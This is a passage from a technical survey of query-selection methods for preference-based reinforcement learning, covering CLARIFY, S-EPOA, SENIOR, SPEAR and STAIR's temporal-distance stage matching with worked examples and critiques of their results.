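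PB² does not follow such a simple pattern. It lost its early lead in open navigation, but in the maze it started behind and finished ahead. With eight labels it scored 19 in the maze, while the other methods scored 30 to 36, but with 20 labels it scored 146 to QPA's 111. A few labels spread over three agents may be too few for any of them to learn the route through a maze. On the DMControl tasks, PB² gained nothing over QPA when the teacher was perfect, so training the extra agents was worthwhile there only when the teacher struggled with close comparisons.

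Pushing too hard for variety makes the agents worse at the task. EnQuery's four policies reached the goal in 91 percent of trials at the chosen strength, $\kappa = 0.0625$, compared with 94 percent for the original policy, but the rate fell rapidly once $\kappa$ exceeded 0.07. For PB² on Walker-walk, multiplying the bonus by 0.1 to 0.25 worked best, and multiplying it by 1 was worse. Three or four agents did better than two, but adding a fifth did not help. Driss and colleagues suspect that five agents spread the questions too thinly. With ten questions per round, three agents form three pairings with about three questions each, while five agents form ten pairings with one each.

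Training extra agents also takes more computation. PB² trains three policies and a classifier, while QPA trains one policy. DAPPER's settings imply about 4.9 million simulated steps for every ten questions, nearly ten times the 500,000 steps in a full DMControl run. A fast simulator can handle that, but a physical robot making 50 decisions a second would need 27 hours of movement to produce ten questions that a person answers in about 70 seconds. Choosing a varied batch from an existing pool adds seconds at most, so it makes sense to try that first and train extra agents only if the pool lacks variety.

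## Keeping questions that a person can answer

Rules based on disagreement or entropy assume that the teacher can answer any question. But reward models tend to disagree most about clips with nearly equal returns, and people often can't tell such clips apart. For *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues labelled 60 pairs at each of several return gaps, and their labels matched the true reward less often as the gap shrank. Mu and colleagues ran a similar test for *CLARIFY* in which people could skip pairs, and smaller gaps led to more skips and more mistakes on the pairs that labellers answered. Other pairs are hard because the clips show different stages of a task, and these need a different remedy.

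People who guess on pairs they can't judge, instead of skipping them, produce many wrong labels. If a person can judge only a quarter of the pairs and guesses on the rest, 37.5 percent of the labels are wrong, nearly four times the rate for B-Pref's mistaken teacher.

### Learning which clips a teacher can tell apart

CLARIFY still selects pairs by disagreement, but it first filters out most of the pairs that the teacher probably couldn't answer. It works with a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. To predict which pairs are answerable, it trains an encoder, a network that turns each 50-step clip into a point in a 16-dimensional space. The farther apart two points are, the more easily the teacher should be able to distinguish the clips.

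Two training objectives shape this space. The ambiguity loss uses only whether the teacher answered. If $z_0$ and $z_1$ are the points for the two clips in a query and $d$ is the distance between them, the loss is

$$L_{\text{amb}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\,[d(z_0, z_1)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\,[d(z_0, z_1)].$$

Minimising this loss moves the two clips in an answered pair apart and the two in a skipped pair together, so skips are useful training data here. On its own, the loss overfits when labels are few and can map all the ambiguous clips to a single point. It also doesn't depend on which clip the person preferred.

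The quadrilateral loss uses the winners. It takes two answered queries at a time, with winners $w$ and $w'$ and losers $l$ and $l'$:

$$L_{\text{quad}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(w, w') + d(l, l') - d(w, l') - d(w', l)\,].$$

This loss is low when winners lie close to other winners and far from the losers of other queries. In a made-up example, the clips lie on a line, with the first query's winner at 0.9 and loser at 0.1, and the second's at 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −1.2. If the second query's winner and loser swap places, this loss rises to +1.2. The ambiguity loss does not change, because the distances within each query are still 0.8 and 0.6.

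Combining queries also multiplies the training data, since 100 answers form 4,950 pairs of queries. Some of these pairs are misleading, because each winner was only preferred to one other clip. With randomly drawn clips, there is a one in six chance that the winner of one query is worse than the loser of another. This happens less often when the teacher answers only clear comparisons.

The system then selects queries as follows:

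1. Ask about 50 random pairs, then train the encoder and the reward models.
2. Compute the distance between the clips in each candidate pair and sort the distances into bins.
3. For each bin, estimate from past queries the share $c$ that the teacher could answer.
4. Compute $\max(0, 2c-1)$ and $c/(1-c)$ for each bin, rescale each quantity to sum to 1 over the bins, and average the two to get the bin's weight.
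5. Keep or reject candidates at random so that bins with higher weights are better represented. This is called rejection sampling.
6. Ask about the remaining pairs with the highest disagreement, retrain, and return to step 2.

Here is a made-up case with three bins:

| Distance between clips | Share answerable | Share of candidates | Share after rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 50% | 5.5% |
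| Medium | 50% | 30% | 13.2% |
| Long | 80% | 20% | 81.3% |

The filter raises the expected share of answerable pairs from 41 to 73 percent. The final step probably reduces this gain, because selecting by disagreement still tends to pick the closer of the remaining pairs.

A simpler filter, which needs no encoder, would drop pairs with similar predicted returns. *CLARIFY* doesn't include this filter in its ablations, so it is unclear how much the learned distances add.

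### How much a usable label has to be worth

Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY with a scripted teacher that skips a pair of clips when their total rewards differ by less than $\epsilon$ times the average clip's total. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and an average total of 200, for example, it skips any pair whose totals differ by less than 100. The table shows the percentage of queries that this teacher could answer at $\epsilon = 0.5$. The last column is the percentage for random selection divided by the percentage for disagreement-based selection.

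| Task | Random | Disagreement | CLARIFY | Random ÷ disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 50.33 | 12.67 | 62.67 | 4.0 |
| Walker-walk | 36.28 | 15.64 | 46.86 | 2.3 |
| Dial-turn | 46.95 | 31.67 | 76.33 | 1.5 |
| Sweep-into | 36.67 | 25.60 | 68.67 | 1.4 |

In the hammer task, a robot arm picks up a hammer and drives in a nail. With 1,000 queries, these shares give about 127 usable labels when queries are chosen by disagreement, 503 when they are chosen at random and 627 when they are chosen by CLARIFY. For disagreement to match random choice, each of its usable labels would have to be as useful as about four random ones.

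The agents' results suggest that the disagreement labels were worth even more than that. Shin and colleagues' disagreement method succeeded in 14.80 percent of hammer trials, compared with 0.14 percent for the random baseline, and it also beat the baseline on the other eight tasks. But the two methods may have differed in other ways besides their queries.

Results from the paper that supplied the datasets, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024), support the same conclusion. Its scripted teacher labels close pairs as equal instead of skipping them, so the disagreement method loses no labels. On hammer, that method scored 6.0 percent with 500 labels, against 5.7 percent for random queries, and 6.3 against 8.0 percent with 1,000. Its average over eight other tasks was 43 percent against 40 with 500 labels, and 43 against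 44 with 1,000. If its queries were several times as valuable, it should have scored much higher than the baseline, especially since it used seven reward models and the baseline used three. However, a tie label may be less informative than a clear preference.

The dial-turn results suggest that the random baseline in *CLARIFY* had barely learned the reward. Choi and colleagues list the same data quality for this task as *CLARIFY* does, and agents trained on the true reward scored about the same in both papers. Choi and colleagues found that an agent trained with a reward of zero everywhere succeeded 16 percent of the time, while one trained on 500 random queries succeeded 50 percent of the time. In *CLARIFY*, the random baseline reached only 14 percent, although about 470 of its 1,000 queries were usable.

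The loss of close comparisons may explain part of that failure, and so may the amount of training. Mu and colleagues used the published code for Preference Transformer for the random baseline, while a method that selects queries in batches has to retrain its reward models as it goes. Training length matters a lot in this setting. When Choi and colleagues increased it from 300 to 5,000 passes over the labels, success with random queries rose from 10 to 33 percent on one button-pressing task and from 10 to 32 percent on closing a box.

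The comparison between CLARIFY and the disagreement method is more informative, since both select in batches and use the same reward-model design. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, CLARIFY did better on all nine tasks. It scored 27 percent against 15 on hammer, 78 against 57 on dial-turn and 68 against 61 on sweep-into. But a version of CLARIFY without the two losses, which should behave much like the disagreement method, scored only 40 percent on sweep-into, so details of the set-up can evidently shift a score by 20 points.

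When Mu and colleagues chose only the pairs most likely to be answerable, success fell from 78 percent with the full method to 61 percent on dial-turn, and from 68 to 49 percent on sweep-into. They think the selected queries were too similar to one another. Another likely reason is that the reward model can already predict the answers to many of the clearest pairs.

### What happened when people answered

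Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY and the disagreement method with human labels on walker-walk, running each method three times with 100 queries per run. The labellers could skip pairs.

| | CLARIFY | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Final return | 421 ± 52 | 266 ± 34 |

Per 100 queries, CLARIFY produced about 55 correct and 8 wrong labels, while disagreement-based selection produced about 36 correct and 18 wrong. The number of answers differed little, so CLARIFY's advantage came mostly from more accurate answers.

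People answered 53 percent of the disagreement queries, while the scripted teacher could answer only 16 percent on the same task. Guessing could explain the difference. Suppose that people always judge clear pairs correctly and either skip ambiguous ones or answer them at random. An accuracy of 67 percent then means that a third of the answered pairs were clear, which is 18 percent of all the disagreement queries. The same calculation gives 47 percent for CLARIFY. These results are close to the scripted teacher's answer rates of 16 and 47 percent. With three runs per method, the match could be partly luck, but it suggests that the scripted teacher's threshold for skipping is about right and that people often guess where it would skip.

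The researchers did the labelling themselves, and their instructions closely followed the true reward: first stability, then speed, then an upright posture. People who didn't know the task would probably make more mistakes.

### Choosing clips by skill or by movement

CLARIFY can only choose among clips that already exist. S-EPOA works with an agent that is still learning, so it can also make the clips themselves more distinct. Before any labelling, the agent practises a range of skills. Each skill has a code $z$, which the policy receives as an extra input, and the agent earns

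$$r = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s).$$

This reward is high in states that are typical of the current skill but rare overall, so different codes come to produce different behaviour. Another network then estimates the return $R(z)$ of each skill under the learned reward, scaled from 0 to 1. If $D$ is the disagreement about a pair, also scaled from 0 to 1, the pair's score is

$$\big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\,(1 + D).$$

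A pair with full disagreement and no difference in skill returns scores 2, less than the 2.25 for a pair halfway up both scales. But a pair with no disagreement and the largest possible difference in returns also scores 2, so the rule can still select questions whose answers all the models already predict.

Mu and colleagues tested this rule with a teacher that answers at random when two trajectories' returns are too close. Compared with the disagreement rule, the rule raised the share of queries this teacher could judge by 16 percentage points on Cheetah-run and 22 on Walker-run, but by only 2 and 3 on the two Quadruped tasks. The test somewhat favours S-EPOA because this teacher, much like the rule, compares the returns of whole trajectories, whereas a person sees only 50 steps of each.

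The researchers also labelled 20 queries themselves in each of three runs per method. Their answers matched the true reward more often for S-EPOA's queries than for those of three other methods.

On Quadruped-run, the skill practice improved learning with or without the new selection rule, and adding the rule improved it further. The practice lasted a million steps, about a hundred times as long as PEBBLE's exploration phase. S-EPOA also learned faster with a teacher that never made mistakes, so part of its benefit does not come from avoiding unanswerable questions.

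In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) choose clips of a robot arm by how the arm moves, without using the reward models. For each clip, they measure how tightly the gripper's positions cluster, and keep the 30 percent of pairs with the most movement. They then find the main axis of movement in each clip and select the pairs whose axes differ most. This avoids asking people to compare two clips in which the arm hovers in place, or two in which it makes nearly the same reach.

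The formula for comparing axes can rank two clips with identical motion as the most distinct pair. It takes the dot product of two unit vectors, one along each axis, and treats the lowest value, −1, as the greatest difference. But an axis has no forward direction, so the method that finds it can return a vector pointing either way. Unless the code fixes the sign, the vectors for two identical motions can point in opposite directions and score −1.

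Ni and colleagues report that, on six Meta-World tasks with budgets of 250 to 1,000 labels, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53 to 86 percent. Adding it to MRN, a method that also adjusts the reward model to improve the agent's value estimates, raised the rate from 54 to 97 percent. SENIOR also changes exploration by giving the agent a bonus for visiting states that it has seldom visited but that resemble those in the labelled clips. The selection rule and the exploration bonus each improved on MRN when tested separately, and the combination did best.

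The scripted teacher in these experiments could answer any pair correctly, so easier questions can't explain these gains. Clips with more movement may instead help by covering more of the task. When the researchers made 10 percent of the labels wrong on two tasks, success fell sharply, so the method offers little protection against human mistakes.

### Weighing information by the chance of an answer

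The teacher can also be a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) shows such a model two images of a robot arm and asks which is closer to completing the task, and the model may decline to answer. Each comparison took about 30 seconds, several times as long as a person needs, so unanswered questions waste a lot of time here too.

SPEAR trains a small network on the model's past responses to predict the probability $A$ that it will answer a given question. The score is this probability times the information gain:

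$$\text{score} = A \times I.$$

If a refusal provides no information about the reward, the expected information from asking about a pair equals the information an answer would provide times the chance of getting one. Suppose one pair would provide 0.35 bits but has a 20 percent chance of an answer, and another would provide 0.10 bits with a 90 percent chance. They score 0.07 and 0.09, so the second ranks higher. Unlike S-EPOA's formula, this one gives a score of zero to any pair that is certain to go unanswered or whose answer would be uninformative. SPEAR then picks a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs.

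Wu and colleagues measured how five vision-language models respond to pairs of frames from the same demonstration. The models should prefer the later frame, and frames that are farther apart are easier to distinguish.

| Frames apart | Declined to answer | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

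The models declined to answer most of the hardest pairs, and almost four in ten of the answers they did give were wrong. Keeping only answerable pairs should therefore remove many wrong labels as well as refusals.

To compare selection rules without the cost of so many real queries, Wu and colleagues built a simulated teacher with similar rates of refusal and error. They tested four rules on a drawer-opening task, over five runs each:

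| Score | Success halfway | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 14 ± 16% |
| Information gain | 3% | 21 ± 19% |
| Chance of an answer | 22% | 70 ± 24% |
| Product of the two | 58% | 81 ± 13% |

Choosing questions by information gain alone barely improved on random choice, while choosing them by the chance of an answer alone helped much more. Multiplying the two measures worked best, with the clearest lead halfway through training. As in the CLARIFY experiments, choosing only the easiest questions did worse than also considering how informative the answers would be.

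With a real vision-language model as the teacher on the same task, SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach 30 percent success, while an earlier method that picks queries at random needed 1,640. The teacher declined 30 percent of SPEAR's queries and 56 percent of the random ones, leaving 676 and 729 usable answers. SPEAR therefore needed 41 percent fewer queries but only 7 percent fewer usable answers, so nearly all of the reduction came from avoiding refusals rather than from more informative labels. Total time, including training the predictor, fell from 13.6 to 9.1 hours.

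### Telling the person what to look for

A person may struggle to choose between two trajectory segments that differ in several ways at once. For example, a robot carrying coffee might take one route that stays farther from a laptop or another that stays farther from a person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds a short explanation to such queries. The robot states which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the person, and asks the user to focus on it.

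The robot has already seen demonstrations and has a list of named features. An earlier method identifies which features the robot learned well from the demonstrations, which it learned poorly and which are irrelevant. The system keeps its estimates for the well-learned features, discards them for the poorly learned ones and assumes weights near zero for the irrelevant ones. Selecting queries by information gain then favours pairs that differ in the poorly learned features. Averaged over 20 simulated settings, this starting point raised the reward by 13 percent after five queries and 11 percent after ten, compared with the usual approach of keeping everything inferred from the demonstrations.

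In a study with 12 participants, Merker and colleagues tested the new starting point and the explanations separately and together, with ten queries per task. Each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload. But they didn't significantly change how well participants felt they could express what the robot needed to learn, and participants showed no clear preference for having them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The robot received the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study didn't test what happens when it directs people to the wrong one.

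The participant's uncertainty reflects a real limitation. If users judge only the distance to the person, the robot can learn from their answers that more distance is better, but not how close to the laptop it may go to achieve it. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, the learned reward improved over the first few explained queries and then got worse. Each answer strengthened the weight on the named feature, and the other weights shrank because the system limits their overall size. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when to do so.

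Explanations also require features that the robot can name. Most reward models in this field take joint angles and positions as input, and disagreement within an ensemble doesn't show which aspect of the behaviour is in doubt.

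## Learning temporal distance and matching segments by stage

Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a window. One clip shows it reaching smoothly for the handle, and another shows it pulling the handle in jerks. A person could reasonably prefer the first clip because the movement is smoother, or the second because the window is nearly open. Either answer would reveal little about how to reach or how to pull. Comparing two clips of pulling would be more useful, because the answer would show which way of pulling works better.

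Luan and colleagues call this problem stage misalignment. Their method, STAIR (NeurIPS 2025), favours pairs of clips from the same stage. They cite a theory from cognitive science that people divide what they watch into separate events, and they expect comparing clips from different events to take more mental effort.

One way to match clips by stage is to label the stages by hand. *χ₀* (2026) does this for long robot-arm tasks, where the policy can apply the wrong behaviour because states from different stages look alike. But someone has to decide where each stage begins, and people may divide the same task differently. STAIR works without stage labels. It learns how hard it is for the current policy to get from one state to another, and treats states that are easy to reach from each other as part of the same stage.

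### The procedure

STAIR is an extension of PEBBLE and works as follows:

1. Let the agent explore for 9,000 steps without labels.
2. Run the current policy and store the new behaviour twice, in the replay buffer and in a small temporary buffer.
3. If a feedback round is due, draw random pairs of clips from the replay buffer. Score each pair by the distance between its clips and by the disagreement among the reward models.
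4. Show the teacher the highest-scoring pairs and retrain the reward models on all the labels.
5. Train the distance network on the temporary buffer, then empty that buffer.
6. Recompute the stored rewards, train the policy and return to step 2.

On the robot-arm tasks, STAIR asks 50 questions every 5,000 steps, so a budget of 5,000 labels lasts for 500,000 steps.

### Measuring how far apart two states are

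Start the agent in state $x$, let it follow its policy and stop it at a random moment. At every step it continues with probability $\gamma$ and stops with probability $1-\gamma$. The discounted state occupancy of $y$ is the probability that the agent is in $y$ when it stops:

$$p_\gamma(y \mid x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, P(s_k = y \mid s_0 = x).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent runs for about 100 steps on average.

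Occupancy alone is a poor measure of distance because it also depends on how long the agent stays in $y$. If the policy ends every attempt by holding the handle still, that final state has a high occupancy from almost any starting point. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, correct for this by comparing the occupancy of $y$ from $x$ with its occupancy when the agent starts in $y$ itself. The result is the successor distance:

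$$d(x, y) = \log \frac{p_\gamma(y \mid y)}{p_\gamma(y \mid x)}.$$

The distance from a state to itself is zero, because the two occupancies are then equal.

Myers and colleagues define the distance using the best available policy for reaching $y$. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, use the agent's current policy instead, and STAIR does the same. Jiang and colleagues show that this version equals

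$$d(x, y) = -\log \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H}\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps the agent takes to reach $y$ for the first time. To be in $y$ when it stops, the agent must first keep going for $H$ steps, which has probability $\gamma^H$. After that, its chances are the same as if it had started in $y$.

If the trip always takes $H$ steps, the distance is $H \log(1/\gamma)$, or about 0.01 per step when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The distance also increases when the agent may fail to arrive:

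| Trip from $x$ to $y$ | Distance | Equivalent certain trip |
|---|---|---|
| always takes 10 steps | 0.10 | 10 steps |
| always takes 50 steps | 0.50 | 50 steps |
| takes 10 steps half the time, otherwise never arrives | 0.79 | 79 steps |
| takes 10 steps one time in 20, otherwise never arrives | 3.10 | 308 steps |
| never arrives | infinite | – |

In temporal distance, a handle one centimetre away is far if the arm usually fails to grasp it. Two moments in the same gait are close even if the legs are in different positions, because the robot passes from one to the other in a few steps. Lee and colleagues' coverage rule uses the straight-line distance between lists of joint angles, which would put those moments much farther apart.

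The successor distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from $x$ to $y$ is never more than the distance from $x$ to $z$ plus the distance from $z$ to $y$. It is a quasimetric rather than an ordinary metric because the distance from $x$ to $y$ can differ from the distance from $y$ to $x$. Myers and colleagues give the example of a mountain that is harder to climb than to slide down. Similarly, a policy that has learned to open a window rarely closes it again, so the distance from open to closed is much larger than the distance from closed to open.

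### Learning the distance from the agent's behaviour

The system can't calculate these occupancies directly when there are infinitely many possible states. It estimates them by contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise which states follow which:

1. Pick a state $x_i$ from a recorded trajectory and a random number of steps $j$ from the same stopping rule. Let $y_i$ be the state $j$ steps later.
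2. Repeat this to collect a batch of $B$ pairs.
3. Have the network compute a score $f(x_i, y_j)$ for every combination of a starting state and a later state in the batch.
4. Adjust the network so that the true combinations score higher than the others.

The loss for step 4 is the symmetric version of InfoNCE:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_i,y_j)}} + \log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_j,y_i)}}\right].$$

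The first fraction is the probability the network assigns to the right later state for $x_i$ among all the later states in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right starting state for $y_i$. In a batch of two, if the true later state scores 2 and the other scores 0, the first probability is 0.88 and adds 0.13 to the loss. A network that couldn't tell the two states apart would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

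With large batches, the best possible score is

$$f^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p_\gamma(y \mid x)}{C\,p(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is how often $y$ occurs as a later state overall and $C$ is a constant. Subtracting $f^*(x,y)$ from $f^*(y,y)$ cancels both $C$ and $p(y)$, which leaves the successor distance.

STAIR avoids the subtraction by building the score from two parts, $f(x,y) = c(y) - d(x,y)$. The part $c(y)$ accounts for how common the later state is, and the system discards it after training. The other part is the distance. Its network has a special structure that guarantees the triangle inequality. Myers and colleagues use

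$$d(x,y) = \max_i \max\big(0,\, h_i(x)-h_i(y)\big) + \lVert g(x)-g(y)\rVert,$$

where $h$ and $g$ are learned descriptions of a state. The last term is the same in both directions, while the term with $h$ can differ.

The two clips in a query often come from different episodes, so the network has to estimate distances between states that never occurred on the same path. The triangle inequality helps it do this. Myers and colleagues tested this ability in a two-dimensional navigation task. They trained the network on four types of path and had the agent navigate to random goals, some of which required combining parts of different paths. The agent reached about 80 percent of the goals, compared with around 50 percent for the best earlier method.

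Jiang and colleagues tested the learned distance in a spiral maze, using 100 random episodes of 50 steps each. The learned distances closely followed the true path lengths, while two earlier similarity measures did not. In a maze with randomly coloured walls, they also compared four ways of building the score, and the two-part version worked best.

STAIR uses the distance in a harder setting than Jiang and colleagues do. They compare only states from the same episode, to reward an agent for reaching places far from where it has already been. STAIR also compares states across episodes, and in its door and window tasks the object is placed at random. If its position changes between episodes, the arm can never get from a state with the door on the left to one with the door on the right, so the true distance between them is infinite. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen in environments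 where some states can't be reached from others.

The network will still produce a finite estimate, but the door's position may distort it. During training, the network can often match a later state to its starting state because the door is in the same place in both. It could then learn to recognise door positions instead of progress through the task. Comparing clips from the same moment of the task with the door in different places would test for this. If the distances between those clips are large, the stage score partly measures where the door is.

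### Why the distance has to be relearned

A simpler measure of stage would be the time step at which each clip was recorded. This works for a fixed policy but not for one that is improving. Suppose an early policy takes 150 steps to reach the handle and a later one takes 30. At step 100, the early policy is still reaching while the later one may already have opened the window. The system can't update the step numbers of old clips, but it can recompute their distances whenever the distance network changes.

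The distance network needs fresh data because contrastive learning recovers distances under the policy that produced the behaviour. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these are not the shortest possible distances. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) notes that methods that learn distances directly from recorded trajectories have limited ability to find shortest paths. That is a drawback for planning a route, but STAIR only needs to measure what is easy or hard for the current policy.

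By default, STAIR updates the distance network in every iteration of its training loop and then discards the data it used. When Luan and colleagues updated the network less often, the agents performed worse.

One disadvantage of discarding the data is that the network's distances may be unreliable for clips of behaviour that the policy has abandoned. These clips remain in the replay buffer, but the distance network no longer trains on such behaviour, so its distances for them are extrapolations. Drawing candidates only from recent trajectories, as QPA does, should reduce this problem.

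### From states to clips

The successor distance compares two states, but a query compares two clips. STAIR uses only the first and last state of each clip. If the first clip runs from $a$ to $b$ and the second from $a'$ to $b'$, their stage distance is

$$d_{\text{stage}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[d(a,a') + d(b,b') + d(a,b') + d(b,a')\big].$$

The first two terms are small when the clips start and end in similar situations. The other two compare the start of one clip with the end of the other, so they are small only if neither clip progresses far through the task. Luan and colleagues include them to favour clips that stay within one stage.

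To see how the formula behaves, suppose that an agent moves steadily along a path and can return just as fast, so that every step adds 0.01 to the distance:

| First clip | Second clip | Stage distance |
|---|---|---|
| standing still at step 0 | standing still at step 0 | 0 |
| steps 0 to 50 | steps 0 to 50 | 0.25 |
| steps 0 to 50 | steps 10 to 60 | 0.30 |
| steps 0 to 50 | steps 100 to 150 | 1.00 |

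Clips from similar parts of the path get low distances, as intended. But two clips of an arm hovering in place get a lower distance than two identical clips of useful movement. The formula also ignores everything between the endpoints, so it treats an arm that moves away and comes back as if it had stayed still. By contrast, Ni and colleagues' SENIOR keeps the clips with the most movement.

The order of the clips can matter too, because all four distances run from the first clip to the second. Suppose now that moving backwards is so hard that every backward trip has a distance of 3. If the first clip covers steps 0 to 50 and the second covers steps 60 to 110, the stage distance is 0.60. If the clips are swapped, it is 3. The teacher would be answering the same question either way, but the pair would count as well matched in one order and badly matched in the other.

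Averaging the distances in the two directions would solve this, as would using a distance network that is symmetric by design. In Jiang and colleagues' exploration tasks, a symmetric network performed almost exactly as well as the asymmetric one, so symmetry might reduce performance very little. Anyone who reuses STAIR's published code should check whether it corrects for order.

### Combining stage distance with disagreement

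STAIR doesn't simply select the pairs with the smallest stage distance. Its score also includes disagreement:

$$\text{score} = (c_{\text{stage}} - d_{\text{stage}})\,(c_{\text{state}} + d_{\text{state}}).$$

Here $d_{\text{state}}$ is the disagreement, and the system rescales both $d_{\text{stage}}$ and $d_{\text{state}}$ to between 0 and 1. The constants $c_{\text{stage}}$ and $c_{\text{state}}$, 2 and 0.1 by default, control how much each part matters.

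Consider a well-matched pair with moderate disagreement and a badly matched pair with the highest possible disagreement:

| Pair | $d_{\text{stage}}$ | $d_{\text{state}}$ | Score with $c_{\text{stage}} = 2$ | Score with $c_{\text{stage}} = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Mismatched | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 | 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11 |

The mismatched pair scores higher with the default constants, which give the stage factor a range of 1 to 2 and the disagreement factor a range of 0.1 to 1.1. Matching can therefore at most double a pair's score, while disagreement can multiply it by up to 11. A perfectly matched pair needs a disagreement above 0.45 to outscore a completely mismatched pair with a disagreement of 1. With $c_{\text{stage}} = 1$, matching has a much stronger effect because a completely mismatched pair always scores zero.

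Luan and colleagues tested four combinations of the constants with an error-free teacher. The table gives success rates in percent:

| $c_{\text{stage}}$ | $c_{\text{state}}$ | Door-open, 5,000 labels | Sweep-into, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 87.8 ± 7.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.5 ± 0.4 | 92.3 ± 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 91.1 ± 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.7 ± 1.1 | 93.6 ± 4.8 |

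The STAIR paper concludes that the method doesn't need careful tuning. But door-open leaves almost no room for a difference between settings, and the differences on sweep-into are within the variation between runs. The results therefore don't show how strongly the score should favour matched pairs. A test on door-open with 500 or 2,000 labels would be more informative, because success with those label counts is well below 100 percent.

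### What happens where two stages meet

Luan and colleagues also argue theoretically that their stage distance separates matched pairs from mismatched ones. They assume that every state belongs to exactly one stage, that states in the same stage are at most $\delta_s$ apart, states in different stages at least $\delta_c$ apart, and no two states more than $\Delta$ apart. They derive lower and upper bounds on the distance for four kinds of pair, and both bounds rise as the clips become less well matched.

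The assumption about different stages fails at the boundary between them. The moment before the gripper closes on the handle belongs to one stage and the moment after belongs to the next, but a skilled policy gets from one to the other in a single step. The distance between them is about 0.01, so $\delta_c$ can't be larger than that. Suppose that a stage lasts up to 150 steps, making $\delta_s$ equal to 1.5, and that $\Delta$ is 3. The bounds are then:

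| Where the clips start and end | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| all in the same stage | 0 | 1.5 |
| both start in one stage and end in another | 0.005 | 2.25 |
| both start in one stage but end in different ones | 0.0075 | 2.63 |
| no stage in common | 0.01 | 3 |

The bounds rise from row to row, but the ranges overlap almost completely. A mismatched pair can therefore have a smaller stage distance than a matched one. Suppose reaching ends at step 150 on the steady path from the earlier example. A clip of steps 0 to 50 and one of steps 100 to 150 both show reaching, and their stage distance is 1.00. The clip of steps 100 to 150 and one of steps 151 to 201 show different stages, but their stage distance is only 0.51.

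The assumption is more realistic when the agent often fails to get from one stage to the next. If the arm grasps the handle only one time in 20, the states before and after the grasp are about 3 apart. As the arm masters the grasp, this gap shrinks towards 0.01. The distance therefore shows which steps are difficult for the current policy, and these only sometimes match a person's idea of stages.

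Clip length adds to the problem. STAIR uses 50-step clips, but a trained policy finishes the tasks in Luan and colleagues' preference study within 100 steps, so a single clip can cover half of the task and show both reaching and pulling. The shorter clips that PEBBLE and B-Pref used for Meta-World would cross fewer stage boundaries.

To show that such tasks have stages, Luan and colleagues trained a network to predict the time step of a state from that state alone. They used a million recorded steps from expert policies opening a door, a drawer and a window, half for training and half for testing. The network was right 81 percent of the time. They prove that if a well-calibrated predictor reaches this accuracy, the task scores at least 0.81², or about 0.66 out of 1, on their measure of how cleanly a task divides into stages.

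But this measure can't distinguish stages from steady progress. If a robot moved down a corridor at constant speed, the network could predict every time step perfectly, although the task has only one stage. The proof defines the stages by cutting each trajectory into equal blocks of time. The experiment doesn't show that there are natural boundaries between stages, only that states change in a predictable order as the arm works, which is enough for temporal distance to be meaningful.

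### Benchmark results

Luan and colleagues tested STAIR on six Meta-World tasks, three locomotion tasks and a button-pressing task from RoboDesk, another robot-arm benchmark. They ran each method five times with an oracle teacher and budgets of 1,000 to 20,000 labels. They compared STAIR with PEBBLE, QPA and MRN, as well as RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where its reward models disagree, and RIME, which is designed for teachers who make mistakes.

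STAIR did better than all five on every robot-arm task, with success rates close to 100 percent on most of them. The comparison with PEBBLE is the most useful one for judging the selection rule, because PEBBLE also selected its queries by disagreement and shared most of STAIR's settings. On door-open, Luan and colleagues compared the two at four budgets:

| Labels | STAIR | PEBBLE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
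| 500 | 52 ± 23% | 20 ± 18% | 32 points |
| 2,000 | 78 ± 12% | 29 ± 17% | 49 points |
| 5,000 | 100 ± 0% | 86 ± 13% | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 93 ± 7% | 7 points |

The gain at 2,000 labels is the clearest, at about five standard errors. The other gains are about two and a half standard errors each, so their sizes are less certain. Interpolating between PEBBLE's results suggests that PEBBLE would need roughly 4,600 labels to match STAIR's result with 2,000.

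At the usual 50 questions per round, 500 labels would run out after 50,000 steps. Part of the difference at small budgets may therefore depend on how well each reward model continues to work after labelling stops. Spreading the same 500 questions over the whole run would test this.

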